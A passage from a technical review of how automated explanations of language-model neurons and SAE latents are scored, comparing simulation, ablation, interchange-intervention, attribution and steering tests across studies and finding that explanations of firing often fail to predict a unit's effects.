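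$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ denotes the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ its predictions when neuron $n$ takes the simulated activations, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ its predictions when the neuron is held at its mean. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over tokens. This divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If holding the neuron at its mean changes the predictions by an AvgJSD of 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0.

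The mean is only one possible baseline. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that other researchers replace activations with zeros or add random noise, and that there is no consensus on best practice. They propose using the constant that minimises the model's expected loss. Changing the baseline changes the denominator, so ablation scores are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

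The arithmetic suggests why the OpenAI team found correlation a reasonable proxy for this score. The simulator's values run from 0 to 10, so they need rescaling to $c\,s + d$ before they can replace real activations. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, OpenAI calculated $c$ and $d$ from the correlation between simulated and real activations. If these constants give the best straight-line fit, the remaining mean squared error is $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real activations. Holding the neuron at its mean gives an error of $\sigma^2$. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If the neuron has about the same influence at every token, then

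$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = r^2$$

An explanation with a correlation of 0.8 would have an ablation score of about 0.64, and one with a correlation of 0.12 would have about 0.014.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores in the image classifier ResNet-50. It measured the change in the classifier's loss, which for small perturbations grows with the size of the perturbation rather than its square. The same reasoning gives roughly $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about half of $r^2$. For the study's two kinds of weighted concept list, with average correlations of 0.29 and 0.38, this predicts ablation scores of 0.044 and 0.074, and the measured averages were 0.043 and 0.073. The three earlier methods scored higher than the formula predicts, but only 0.014 to 0.022. According to the study, most of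 OpenAI's explanations also had ablation scores very close to zero on random text.

The two scores can differ when a neuron's effect on the output varies between tokens. For example, an invented neuron might fire equally often on full stops at the ends of sentences and in abbreviations, but affect the output only at the ends of sentences. An explanation that names only one kind of full stop predicts half of the firing and has a correlation of about 0.7. The explanation "full stops at the ends of sentences" would have an ablation score near 1, because its errors occur where the neuron has no effect. "Full stops in abbreviations" would score about 0. Ablation scoring therefore gives more weight to activation errors on tokens where the neuron affects the output.

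The ablation score doesn't test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect. The simulator uses the explanation only to predict firing, and the subject model then produces whatever effect that firing has. OpenAI's two hypothetical full-stop neurons, which fire alike but have different effects, would both get a perfect ablation score for the explanation "full stops". The score also doesn't show how much the model relies on the neuron. Its denominator is the neuron's own effect, so a neuron that barely changes the output can score as well as one that changes it a lot.

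Explanations based on top-activating examples may also miss most of a neuron's effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The top 100 images had more than seven times the average effect per image, but were too few to account for much of the total. The figures could be quite different for language models, where many neurons are close to zero on most tokens.

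### Swapping activations between texts

Holding a neuron's activation at its mean can show that the model depends on the neuron for something, but not that the neuron represents a particular concept. To test for the concept, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on one text while replacing some neurons' activations with those from another text.

One of their tasks is to complete "The capital of Canada is". Suppose the neurons being tested have explanations about places. GPT-2 XL first reads a source text, such as "The capital of Japan is", and the researchers record those neurons' activations at "Japan". The model then reads the base text, "The capital of Canada is". At "Canada", the researchers set the same neurons to the recorded values and let the model compute everything else as usual. If it now answers "Tokyo", the neurons carried enough information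 about the country to change the answer, and the swap counts as a success. Any other answer, including "Ottawa", counts as a failure.

In symbols, let $M(s)$ be the model's run on the source text and $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ its run on the base text with the neurons' activations $a$ taken from the source. If $\tau$ picks out the answer from a run, the swap succeeds when

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

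The share of text pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers chose six concepts that appear in about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of all explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say which of two years came later |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb into the past tense; continue a list of verbs with or without objects |
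| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she" for a name; recall a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the tense that fits "last night"; name the next day of the week |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with a noun; make a pronoun agree with a noun |

They filled each task's template with at least 30 words or phrases that fit the concept and checked that GPT-2 XL completed the texts correctly. They paired the texts at random to make 256 base and source pairs. In layers 1 to 24, they swapped activations at the concept word. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token, because earlier research suggested that the model has moved the relevant information there by then.

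They then ranked the neurons under study, such as all those in one layer, in three ways and swapped the top $K$% of each ranking, for seven values of $K$ from 1 to 100. The explanation ranking favoured neurons with high-scoring explanations that named the concept. The activation ranking favoured neurons that, in the test texts, fired strongly on the concept's words and weakly on other tokens. The random ranking served as a lower bound.

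On every task except numbers, neurons from the explanation ranking changed the answer about as often as random neurons did, while neurons from the activation ranking changed it far more often. On numbers, the explanation ranking beat random selection but still did much worse than the activation ranking. Huang and colleagues conclude that using GPT-4's explanations to decide which neurons to edit works about as well as choosing at random.

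Swapping more neurons changed more answers. Swapping all the MLP neurons had an effect on every task, and the effect was strongest in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, swapping neurons had an effect only when it was done in several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons in the activation ranking, or about 1,280 neurons, produced 80% of the full effect. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

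### Where the causal information was lost

The activation ranking is based only on where neurons fire, not on any measurement of their effects, yet neurons it ranked highly could change the answer. Firing on the right texts was therefore informative about the neurons' role, and the pipeline lost this information somewhere between the activations and the scored explanations.

Wrong explanations could account for some of the loss. Even the best-scoring explanations often mispredicted firing in Huang and colleagues' sentence test, and most neurons in the explanation ranking must have had much lower scores. If GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to locations but the neuron doesn't fire on "Canada" or "Japan", its activation is close to zero on both texts and swapping it has almost no effect. Conversely, a neuron that fires strongly on countries may have an explanation about something else,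 and the ranking will miss it.

The scores could account for more of the loss, since a top-and-random score is weak evidence of whether a neuron fires in a plain sentence about capital cities. Because the ranking combines explanations with their scores, the experiment can't show which was the bigger problem. It would help to compare high-scoring neurons with randomly selected ones, drawing both from the neurons whose explanations name a concept.

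The comparison also favored the activation ranking, which used the test texts themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from general web text. The explanation ranking was also handicapped on rare concepts. If explanations about plural inflection are spread evenly across the layers, each layer has about six, so most of the 64 neurons in even the smallest set (the top 1% of a layer) would have explanations about something else. Verbs, with about 580 neurons per layer, and locations, with about 260, allow a better test, but only for small sets. Numbers have the most, with about 830 per layer, and were the only concept on which the explanations beat random selection.

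Swapping may also test a different property from the one in the explanation. A neuron that fired equally strongly on every place name, and on nothing else, would fit the explanation "locations" perfectly. But its activation would be the same on "Canada" and "Japan", so swapping it would have no effect. The task requires information about which country the text mentions, not just whether it mentions a place. Huang and colleagues' formal definition allows for texts outside the concept, such as one with "college" in place of a year, but in the experiment they filled the templates only with words that belonged to the concept.

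This makes the explanation ranking's poor results less damning on their own. But it doesn't explain why the activation ranking did so much better, because that ranking also favours neurons that fire on place names in general.

### Is the neuron the wrong unit?

A defender of simulation scoring could reply that single neurons rarely change an output on their own, so the test shows a problem with neurons rather than the scores. Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that individual neurons are the best unit of analysis. A model can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons. Each token's vector also carries information past the MLP block, so later layers still receive most of the information about "Canada" after a swap of a few first-layer neurons. The success criterion is also strict. A swap that raised the probability of "Tokyo" from 1% to 20% would count as a failure if "Ottawa" remained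 the most likely answer.

The explanations could be accurate even though no single neuron changed an answer. If the model spreads its information widely enough, no neuron could change an answer by itself. OpenAI's explanations also describe when a neuron fires, and don't claim that one neuron controls a concept.

But the reply doesn't explain the difference between the rankings. All three covered the same neurons, and most of the tests swapped hundreds of them at once. Swapping sets chosen using the activation ranking changed the answers, so sets with large effects existed, but the explanation scores didn't pick them out on most tasks.

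Researchers can also test many explanations together by replacing many units with simulated ones. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) does this with a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block. A language model predicts each latent's activation from its explanation and the text. The researchers then put the result back into the subject model and check how closely the model's behaviour matches its normal behaviour. EleutherAI designed a similar test for SAE latents in layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, using 100 sequences of 64 tokens. This test treats the model's performance with the SAE's own reconstruction as the ceiling, so the explanations aren't penalised for the SAE's errors.

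These tests avoid the problem that a single unit has too little effect to measure. But they share a limitation with ablation scoring, which is that the language model predicts only firing and the subject model determines the effects.

### Do activations show which latents matter?

Replacing neurons with SAE latents may not solve the problem. Zhang and Wang argue that interpretable latents are necessary but not sufficient for explaining what causes a model's behaviour, because a latent's effect also depends on how later layers use it in a given context.

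Researchers describe two latents in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one that fires on definite articles and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The researchers then added each latent's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts, at positions where neither latent was firing. Both directions made the word "aim" more likely on most of the prompts, and their overall effects on the output were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. This isn't very surprising, since the directions had a similarity of 0.74. But accurate explanations of when the latents fire would not show that they have almost the same effect.

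Guo and colleagues examined how well activations predict effects across many latents. Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by correlating activations with that behaviour on ordinary prompts. They then change the chosen latents in the hope of changing the behaviour. The study compares such discovery scores with the effect of a specified change, which it estimates as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

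Here $H$ is the model's activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the researcher's change to them, and $F(H)$ is an output such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by $\Delta(H)$ estimates the effect of a small change, and the study calls this estimate the change's attribution. The calculation takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt.

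The study proves that discovery scores generally can't determine this effect. In the example with two identical neurons, the output was $F = x_2$. A different model with the output $F' = x_1$ would have the same outputs and correlations on every text, because the two activations are always equal. But raising $x_1$ alone by 1 has no effect in the original model and raises the output by 1 in the other. More generally, if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on the observed texts, those texts are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof applies to inferences from activations and outputs alone, and someone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient.

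To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. As a typical observational method, they fitted a straight line relating the output to the model's activation along a latent's direction at the final token. They then used the line's slope to predict the effect of changing the latent.

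When the researchers set one latent to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases with a non-zero effect, depending on the model. The fitted line was right in 17% to 35%, but a prediction of zero counted as wrong, so its score could fall below what guessing would achieve. For GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents in one group had a noticeable estimated effect where the line predicted almost none. Almost none of these latents fired at the final token, the only one the line took into account, so many of the errors came from ignoring earlier tokens.

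In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery method ranked 39 latents for this task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, and it was the only one that met their selection rule.

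They also chose sets of up to ten latents per task and removed them on prompts they had not used for selection. Removing sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or the slope of the fitted line, for every model and task. In three of the four models, attribution also did better on average than the more elaborate discovery method from the Turkish example. Attribution should have some advantage because it already measures how the model responds to a change, so the more informative result is how poorly the usual discovery scores substituted for it.

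These results are compatible with the success of Huang and colleagues' activation ranking. Huang and colleagues compared large sets of neurons with random sets, whereas Guo and colleagues asked which individual latents or small sets have the largest effects, and in which direction. Looking for neurons that fire on the relevant words can help find ones that play some part in a task, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

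Guo and colleagues didn't test explanation scores, but their argument applies even more strongly to simulation scores, because a discovery score at least compares activations with the model's output, while a simulation score ignores the output. Guo and colleagues recommend using discovery scores to find candidates and relying on gradients or interventions for claims about effects. An explanation pipeline could likewise report a unit's attribution for a few chosen outputs alongside its simulation score. That would show how strongly the unit affects those outputs, but someone would still have to choose them.

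## Do explanations predict what happens when a unit is turned up?

In steering, a researcher forces a unit's activation to a high value, lets the model write freely and reads the result, without having to choose an output in advance. If an explanation captures what the unit does in the model, someone who has read only the explanation should be able to recognise the steered text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They also tested whether each explanation predicted when the unit fires, so each explanation got two separate results.

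One of their examples is a latent that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war in what the model writes. The connection is that the latent seems to make phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" more likely. An explainer given only the activating texts would probably write "business competition". A simulator could predict the latent's firing well from that phrase, but someone who turned the latent up to get text about business would be surprised by the result.

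### Two tests of the same explanation

For the firing test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads an explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The researchers take the unit's highest activation in each sentence and average these values over each set of five. The explanation passes if

$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}}$$

This test is lenient. The explanation "fruit" would pass even if the neuron fired only on apples, as long as one of the five sentences mentioned an apple.

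In the steering test, the subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while the researchers hold the unit's activation at a fixed value on every token. They do this with four values, which gives 12 texts, and produce 12 more for each of two randomly chosen units. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the explanation and the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits the explanation best. Guessing would be right one time in three.

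The fixed values have to be chosen carefully, because a value that is too weak leaves the text unchanged and one that is too strong makes the model repeat itself. The researchers tuned each value until the model's next-token predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For one explanation about gaming, the steered model wrote that "the game has been updated to the new version of the game".

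The tests covered SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, with 40 from each layer of each SAE. Some SAEs work on the output of the MLP block, and others on the residual stream, which is the token vector that every layer reads and updates. The tests also covered 80 neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

### Explanations written from a unit's effects

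Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual explanations, which are written from texts that activate the unit, with explanations from two methods based on the unit's effect on the output. Both methods use the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary and converts into probabilities for the next token.

Vocabulary projection needs no text at all. Let $v$ be the vector that a unit contributes when it fires, which is the output vector for a neuron and the learned direction for a latent. The method treats $v$ as if it were the model's final token vector and computes

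$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into logits. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the unit promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes an explanation. This method ignores what later layers do with the unit's contribution. Its explanations matched steered text less well for units in early layers, which have many layers after them.

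Token change does include the later layers. The researchers run 32 random text snippets through the model, force the unit's activation to a high value, and rank tokens by the average change in their logits. GPT-4o mini then writes an explanation from the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens. For all the MLP units of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimate that both methods take between a hundredth and a four-hundredth of the computation needed to collect activating texts. Neither method can describe an effect that tokens don't express, such as one that depends on position in the text.

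They also combined the three kinds of explanation, either by pooling the activating texts and token lists in a single prompt for the explainer or by writing three separate explanations and joining them.

### Neurons whose explanations were chosen by simulation score

The results for Llama's neurons bear most directly on simulation scoring. Transluce, an AI research lab, had already published explanations of these neurons. Its pipeline (Choi et al., 2024) generates several explanations of each neuron from texts that activate it, then keeps the one with the best simulation score. The table shows the percentage of neurons whose explanation passed each test, with 95% confidence intervals.

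| Explanation written from | Firing test (%) | Steering test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6 ± 1.4 | 36.9 ± 1.9 |
| Activating texts, best simulation score (Transluce) | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 ± 1.8 | 45.8 ± 1.9 |
| Token change | 74.0 ± 1.7 | 43.8 ± 1.9 |
| All three, data pooled | 86.2 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.9 |
| All three, explanations joined | 84.9 ± 1.4 | 44.6 ± 1.9 |

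Transluce's explanations did best on the firing test, but on the steering test they scored only about six points above guessing. Explanations from vocabulary projection did much worse on firing but clearly better on steering.

The two columns have different baselines, so a correction for guessing makes the contrast clearer. A Llama neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so an explanation with no information should pass the firing test about half the time. Suppose that a share $q$ of explanations always pass and the rest pass only by luck, with probability $c$. The observed pass rate is then $q + (1-q)c$, and

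$$q = \frac{\text{pass rate} - c}{1 - c}$$

For Transluce's explanations, this gives about 80% on firing ($c = 1/2$) and 9% on steering ($c = 1/3$). For vocabulary projection, it gives 42% and 19%. The split into informative and useless explanations is crude, but it shows that the best explanations of firing tell us little about the neurons' effects, at least as this test measures them.

Choosing explanations by simulation score seems to have helped mainly on the firing test. Transluce's explanations had a pass rate 4.2 points higher on that test than the ordinary explanations from activating texts, and the intervals don't overlap. On the steering test, their pass rate was 2.1 points higher, but the intervals overlap. The pipelines may differ in other ways, so the choice by score may not account for the whole gain. These averages over all neurons also don't show whether Transluce's explanations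 with higher simulation scores match the steered text more often than its lower-scoring ones.

### Results for latents

| Latents and test (% passed) | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three, data pooled | All three, explanations joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma residual, firing | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 44.7 ± 2.2 | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 57.7 ± 2.2 |
| Gemma residual, steering | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 66.9 ± 2.1 |
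| Gemma MLP, firing | 50.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 31.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemma MLP, steering | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.2 | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 49.9 ± 2.2 |
| Llama residual, firing | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 18.2 ± 2.2 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Llama residual, steering | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 2.6 | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 75.4 ± 2.5 |

A latent's activation is exactly zero on most text. If it fires on none of the ten sentences, the two averages are equal and the explanation fails, so a useless explanation of a latent would pass far less than half the time. The low firing results therefore don't mean that latents have worse explanations than neurons.

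Results on the steering test depend heavily on the kind of latent. For Gemma's MLP latents, explanations based on activating texts picked out the right texts 35.1% of the time, which is no better than chance because the interval around that figure includes one third. For Llama's residual-stream latents, the same kind of explanation succeeded 72% of the time. One plausible reason is that a latent that fires on a topic often also pushes the model to continue with that topic, so the same phrase describes both what activates the latent and what it does to the output.

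On the steering test, explanations based on outputs clearly beat those based on activating texts for Llama's neurons and Gemma's residual-stream latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that this holds for all models and types of unit, but their figures don't quite support that. On Llama's residual-stream latents, token change did about as well as activating texts, and vocabulary projection did nearly eight points worse. On GPT-2 small's residual-stream latents, all three methods were within about a point of each other, though the researchers call the GPT-2 results noisy.

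The gain from combining methods is more consistent. On Gemma's residual-stream latents, pooling all the data raised the firing result from 56.6% to 66.6% and the steering result from 49.2% to 64.9%. Joined explanations did best on steering for all three groups in the table, but gave up much of the gain on firing. The researchers suspect that length and format matter, because a long explanation gives Gemini more chances to include a word that activates the latent, while a short one is easier to match to steered text. If so, part of the gain on firing comes from how the test works rather than from more accurate explanations. For Llama's neurons, no combination matched Transluce's explanations on firing.

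The researchers also read pairs of explanations for 100 Gemma latents, one from activating texts and one from vocabulary projection. The explanations had passed both tests, but the one from vocabulary projection usually added something. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the vocabulary-projection explanation was more general, in another 23% the two described complementary aspects, and in 13% they had no clear relation. For one latent, the activating texts suggested political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens concerned days, weeks and months.

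Output-based explanations can also help find inputs that make a latent fire. Some SAE latents are called "dead" because they never fire on the texts researchers have collected, so there are no activating examples to show the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took such latents from Gemma 2 2B and used each latent's output-based explanations and token lists to write about 1,600 prompts for it. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, as did 9% of the MLP latents. In most successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. With so many attempts per latent, some of these successes may be luck.

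### A score for the effect itself

Paulo and colleagues had earlier proposed an intervention score, which grades an explanation of a unit's effect. They begin with texts that activate a latent and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers increase the latent's activation there, and it summarises them in a short phrase. On other texts, the subject model writes up to eight tokens with the increase and up to eight without it. The score is

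$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Here $p(z \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that a scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to the explanation $z$ given the text. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about what the passage contains an amplified amount of, and the explanation completes it. If "fruits and vegetables" has a probability of 1% after steered text and 0.1% after normal text, that pair contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

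A very strong intervention can make any unit look interpretable, because the model writes the same thing every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of the same strength, measured by KL divergence. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than those of a random SAE, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. Many latents whose firing was poorly explained had effects that were easy to describe, including the latent for words about reputation.

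Paulo and colleagues report a slight negative correlation between the intervention score and fuzzing alone, at layer 32, but give no coefficient. They found little correlation in the early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout, or in layer 41. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this result more broadly, as a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based one.

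The two scores also apply to different explanations. The fuzzing score is for an explanation written from activating texts, and the intervention score is for one written from promoted tokens. Their correlation shows whether latents with easily described firing also have easily described effects, but not whether an explanation of firing predicts the effect. The steering test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues measures the latter.

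### Latents that detect and latents that drive the output

The link may be weak because some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They used vocabulary projection to find the 20 tokens a latent promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. For example, a latent that both fires on and promotes "primary" gets a high score.

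For the output score, they add a large amount to the latent's activation while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience,". They then look at the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its probability is $p$ and its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the increase in $P$ over the model's normal predictions.

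They scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. Both were low in the next layers. In the last third, output scores rose and input scores fell to nearly zero. Few latents scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues steered a latent in layer 8 that fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Weak steering had no effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". They also steered a latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, this made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. A correct explanation of when the "primary" latent fires would be a poor guide to what steering it does, although the repeated "school" makes sense once you know what the latent detects.

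A latent with an input score near zero fires on different tokens from those it promotes, but its firing may still be easy to explain. The "hair" latent might fire on "her" or "long" in descriptions of people, and an explainer could describe that pattern. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing and detection scores on Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. The scores didn't drop in the late layers, where Arad and colleagues found the lowest input scores. An explanation of when a late-layer latent fires can therefore score well without covering what the latent makes the model write.

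Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps to choose latents for steering. They counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each steered text. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 for all latents to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because both measures increase when a latent produces its own promoted tokens.

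Arad and colleagues got more independent evidence from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods on which SAEs had done badly. The benchmark's own SAE results were 0.191 and 0.140 on two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. After removing latents with output scores below 0.1, they got 0.546 and 0.470, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. But their steering set-up already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so the filter itself raised the scores by about 86% on the first layer and 21% on the second. Simply prompting the model still scored higher, at about 1.07 on both.

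### Choosing latents by activation alone

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well latents steer when AI agents choose them by their activations. Each of its 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. The agent writes test texts, sees which of 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B fire on them, and submits the one that best represents the concept. This is similar to a person searching a catalogue of explained latents for one to steer, although the benchmark doesn't grade written explanations.

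The benchmark scores how well the latent separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusable ones such as English texts about Portuguese. Like PRISM, it uses the AUC, but rescales it to $100 \times (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$ with a minimum of zero, so chance scores 0. For steering, a GPT-4o judge rates how strongly the model's text expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is how far this rating exceeds the rating for normal text or for text steered in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the scale.

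| Latent chosen by | Separating texts | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (best agent at separating) | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Grok 4.6 (best agent at steering) | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Human experts | 98.92 | 57.75 |

The agents separated texts almost as well as the experts but got little more than half the experts' steering effect. Grok's 31.47 corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 points on the judge's scale, compared with 2.3 for the experts. High selectivity therefore doesn't guarantee a strong effect, though these averages don't show how many individual latents separated the texts well and then failed to steer.

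The agents had little chance to do better, because their search tool returned activations and ranks, not steered text. But some of the experts' latents came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets. The tasks also used layers 9 and 20 of the model's 42, both in the first half, where Arad and colleagues found that most latents had output scores close to zero. Tan and colleagues present the result as a weakness of the agents, but the benchmark is better evidence about the limits of choosing latents by activation than about the agents' ability as researchers.

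### How much can steering tests show?

Steering can push a unit far outside its normal range, so an explanation may fail to match the output only because the situation is artificial. Arad and colleagues' output score uses ten times the activation of the strongest latent on the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the change in the model's predictions, but this means they push units with weak effects the hardest. Two of their four fixed values are negative, although a latent's activation can't normally fall below zero. Half of the texts the judge reads therefore come from steering the model away from what the latent promotes, and the researchers did not treat promotion and suppression separately. When they repeated the test on 800 Gemma latents with KL divergences of 0.5 and 1, the results were similar but the text was more garbled.

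The test also removes the context in which a unit normally fires. An opening such as "I think" has nothing to do with business, so steering the latent described at the start of this section may reveal its link with war but not the trade wars and bidding wars that explain it. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by steering from points where the latent fires. Interchange interventions avoid out-of-range activations because they use only values that occur on real text.

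Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their steering test is fairly noisy. They compared the judge model with three graduate students on 100 latents, and a statistical test supported using the model in place of people. The judge was better than the students at matching explanations to texts. Still, a result near one third could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the steered texts contain no pattern to recognise. No method got above 46% on Llama's neurons, so for many of them the steered texts probably contain no recognisable pattern.

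Noise can't easily explain the differences between methods, since it should affect all of them. Explanations from vocabulary projection were right 6.8 points more often than Transluce's on the same sample of neurons, so some of the steered texts must have contained a recognisable pattern that explanations from activating texts missed. Drawing the two wrong sets from random units also makes the test easier, because an explanation doesn't have to distinguish a unit from others with similar effects.

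Transluce's explanations describe when a unit fires, not what happens when it is steered, so the 39% result does not refute them as accounts of firing, on which they did better than any other method in the comparison. The result matters when people use the explanations to find a unit to steer, as they often do. For Llama's neurons, explanations from vocabulary projection would be a better guide for that search, and producing the token lists takes only a matrix multiplication.

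## Do newer ways of writing and checking explanations remove the problems?

The standard pipeline writes an explanation once, from texts chosen in advance. A person studying the same latent would also invent a sentence, see whether the latent fires on it, and revise the explanation if it doesn't. Some newer methods automate this testing and revision, and one trains the explainer on the results. Another new method uses no simulator and tests whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the model's internal state.

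### Explainers that run their own tests

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system in which GPT-5 handles every step of explaining an SAE latent. It starts from ten texts on Neuronpedia that strongly activate the latent and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, runs the sentence through the subject model and reads the latent's activation. It can then accept the hypothesis, reject it after repeated failures, reword it to fit a partial match, or keep it and try another sentence to find out why the prediction failed. Finally, it reviews the evidence, runs more tests if there are gaps, and merges the accepted hypotheses into one explanation, which can list several separate triggers.

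The loop corrects overly broad explanations that a top-and-random set tends to miss. For one latent in Qwen3-4B, the one-pass explanation was negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Another SAGE explanation includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster", so that latent apparently responds to a particular sequence of letters.

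Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on two measures, using GPT-5 for both methods. The first measure, generative accuracy, tests the latent on sentences written from the explanation alone. It is the share of those sentences on which the latent's activation exceeds half of its highest activation in the ten starting texts. The second is a simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. The table averages the published results over four layers of each model.

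| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one-pass | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Simulation score, one-pass | Simulation score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

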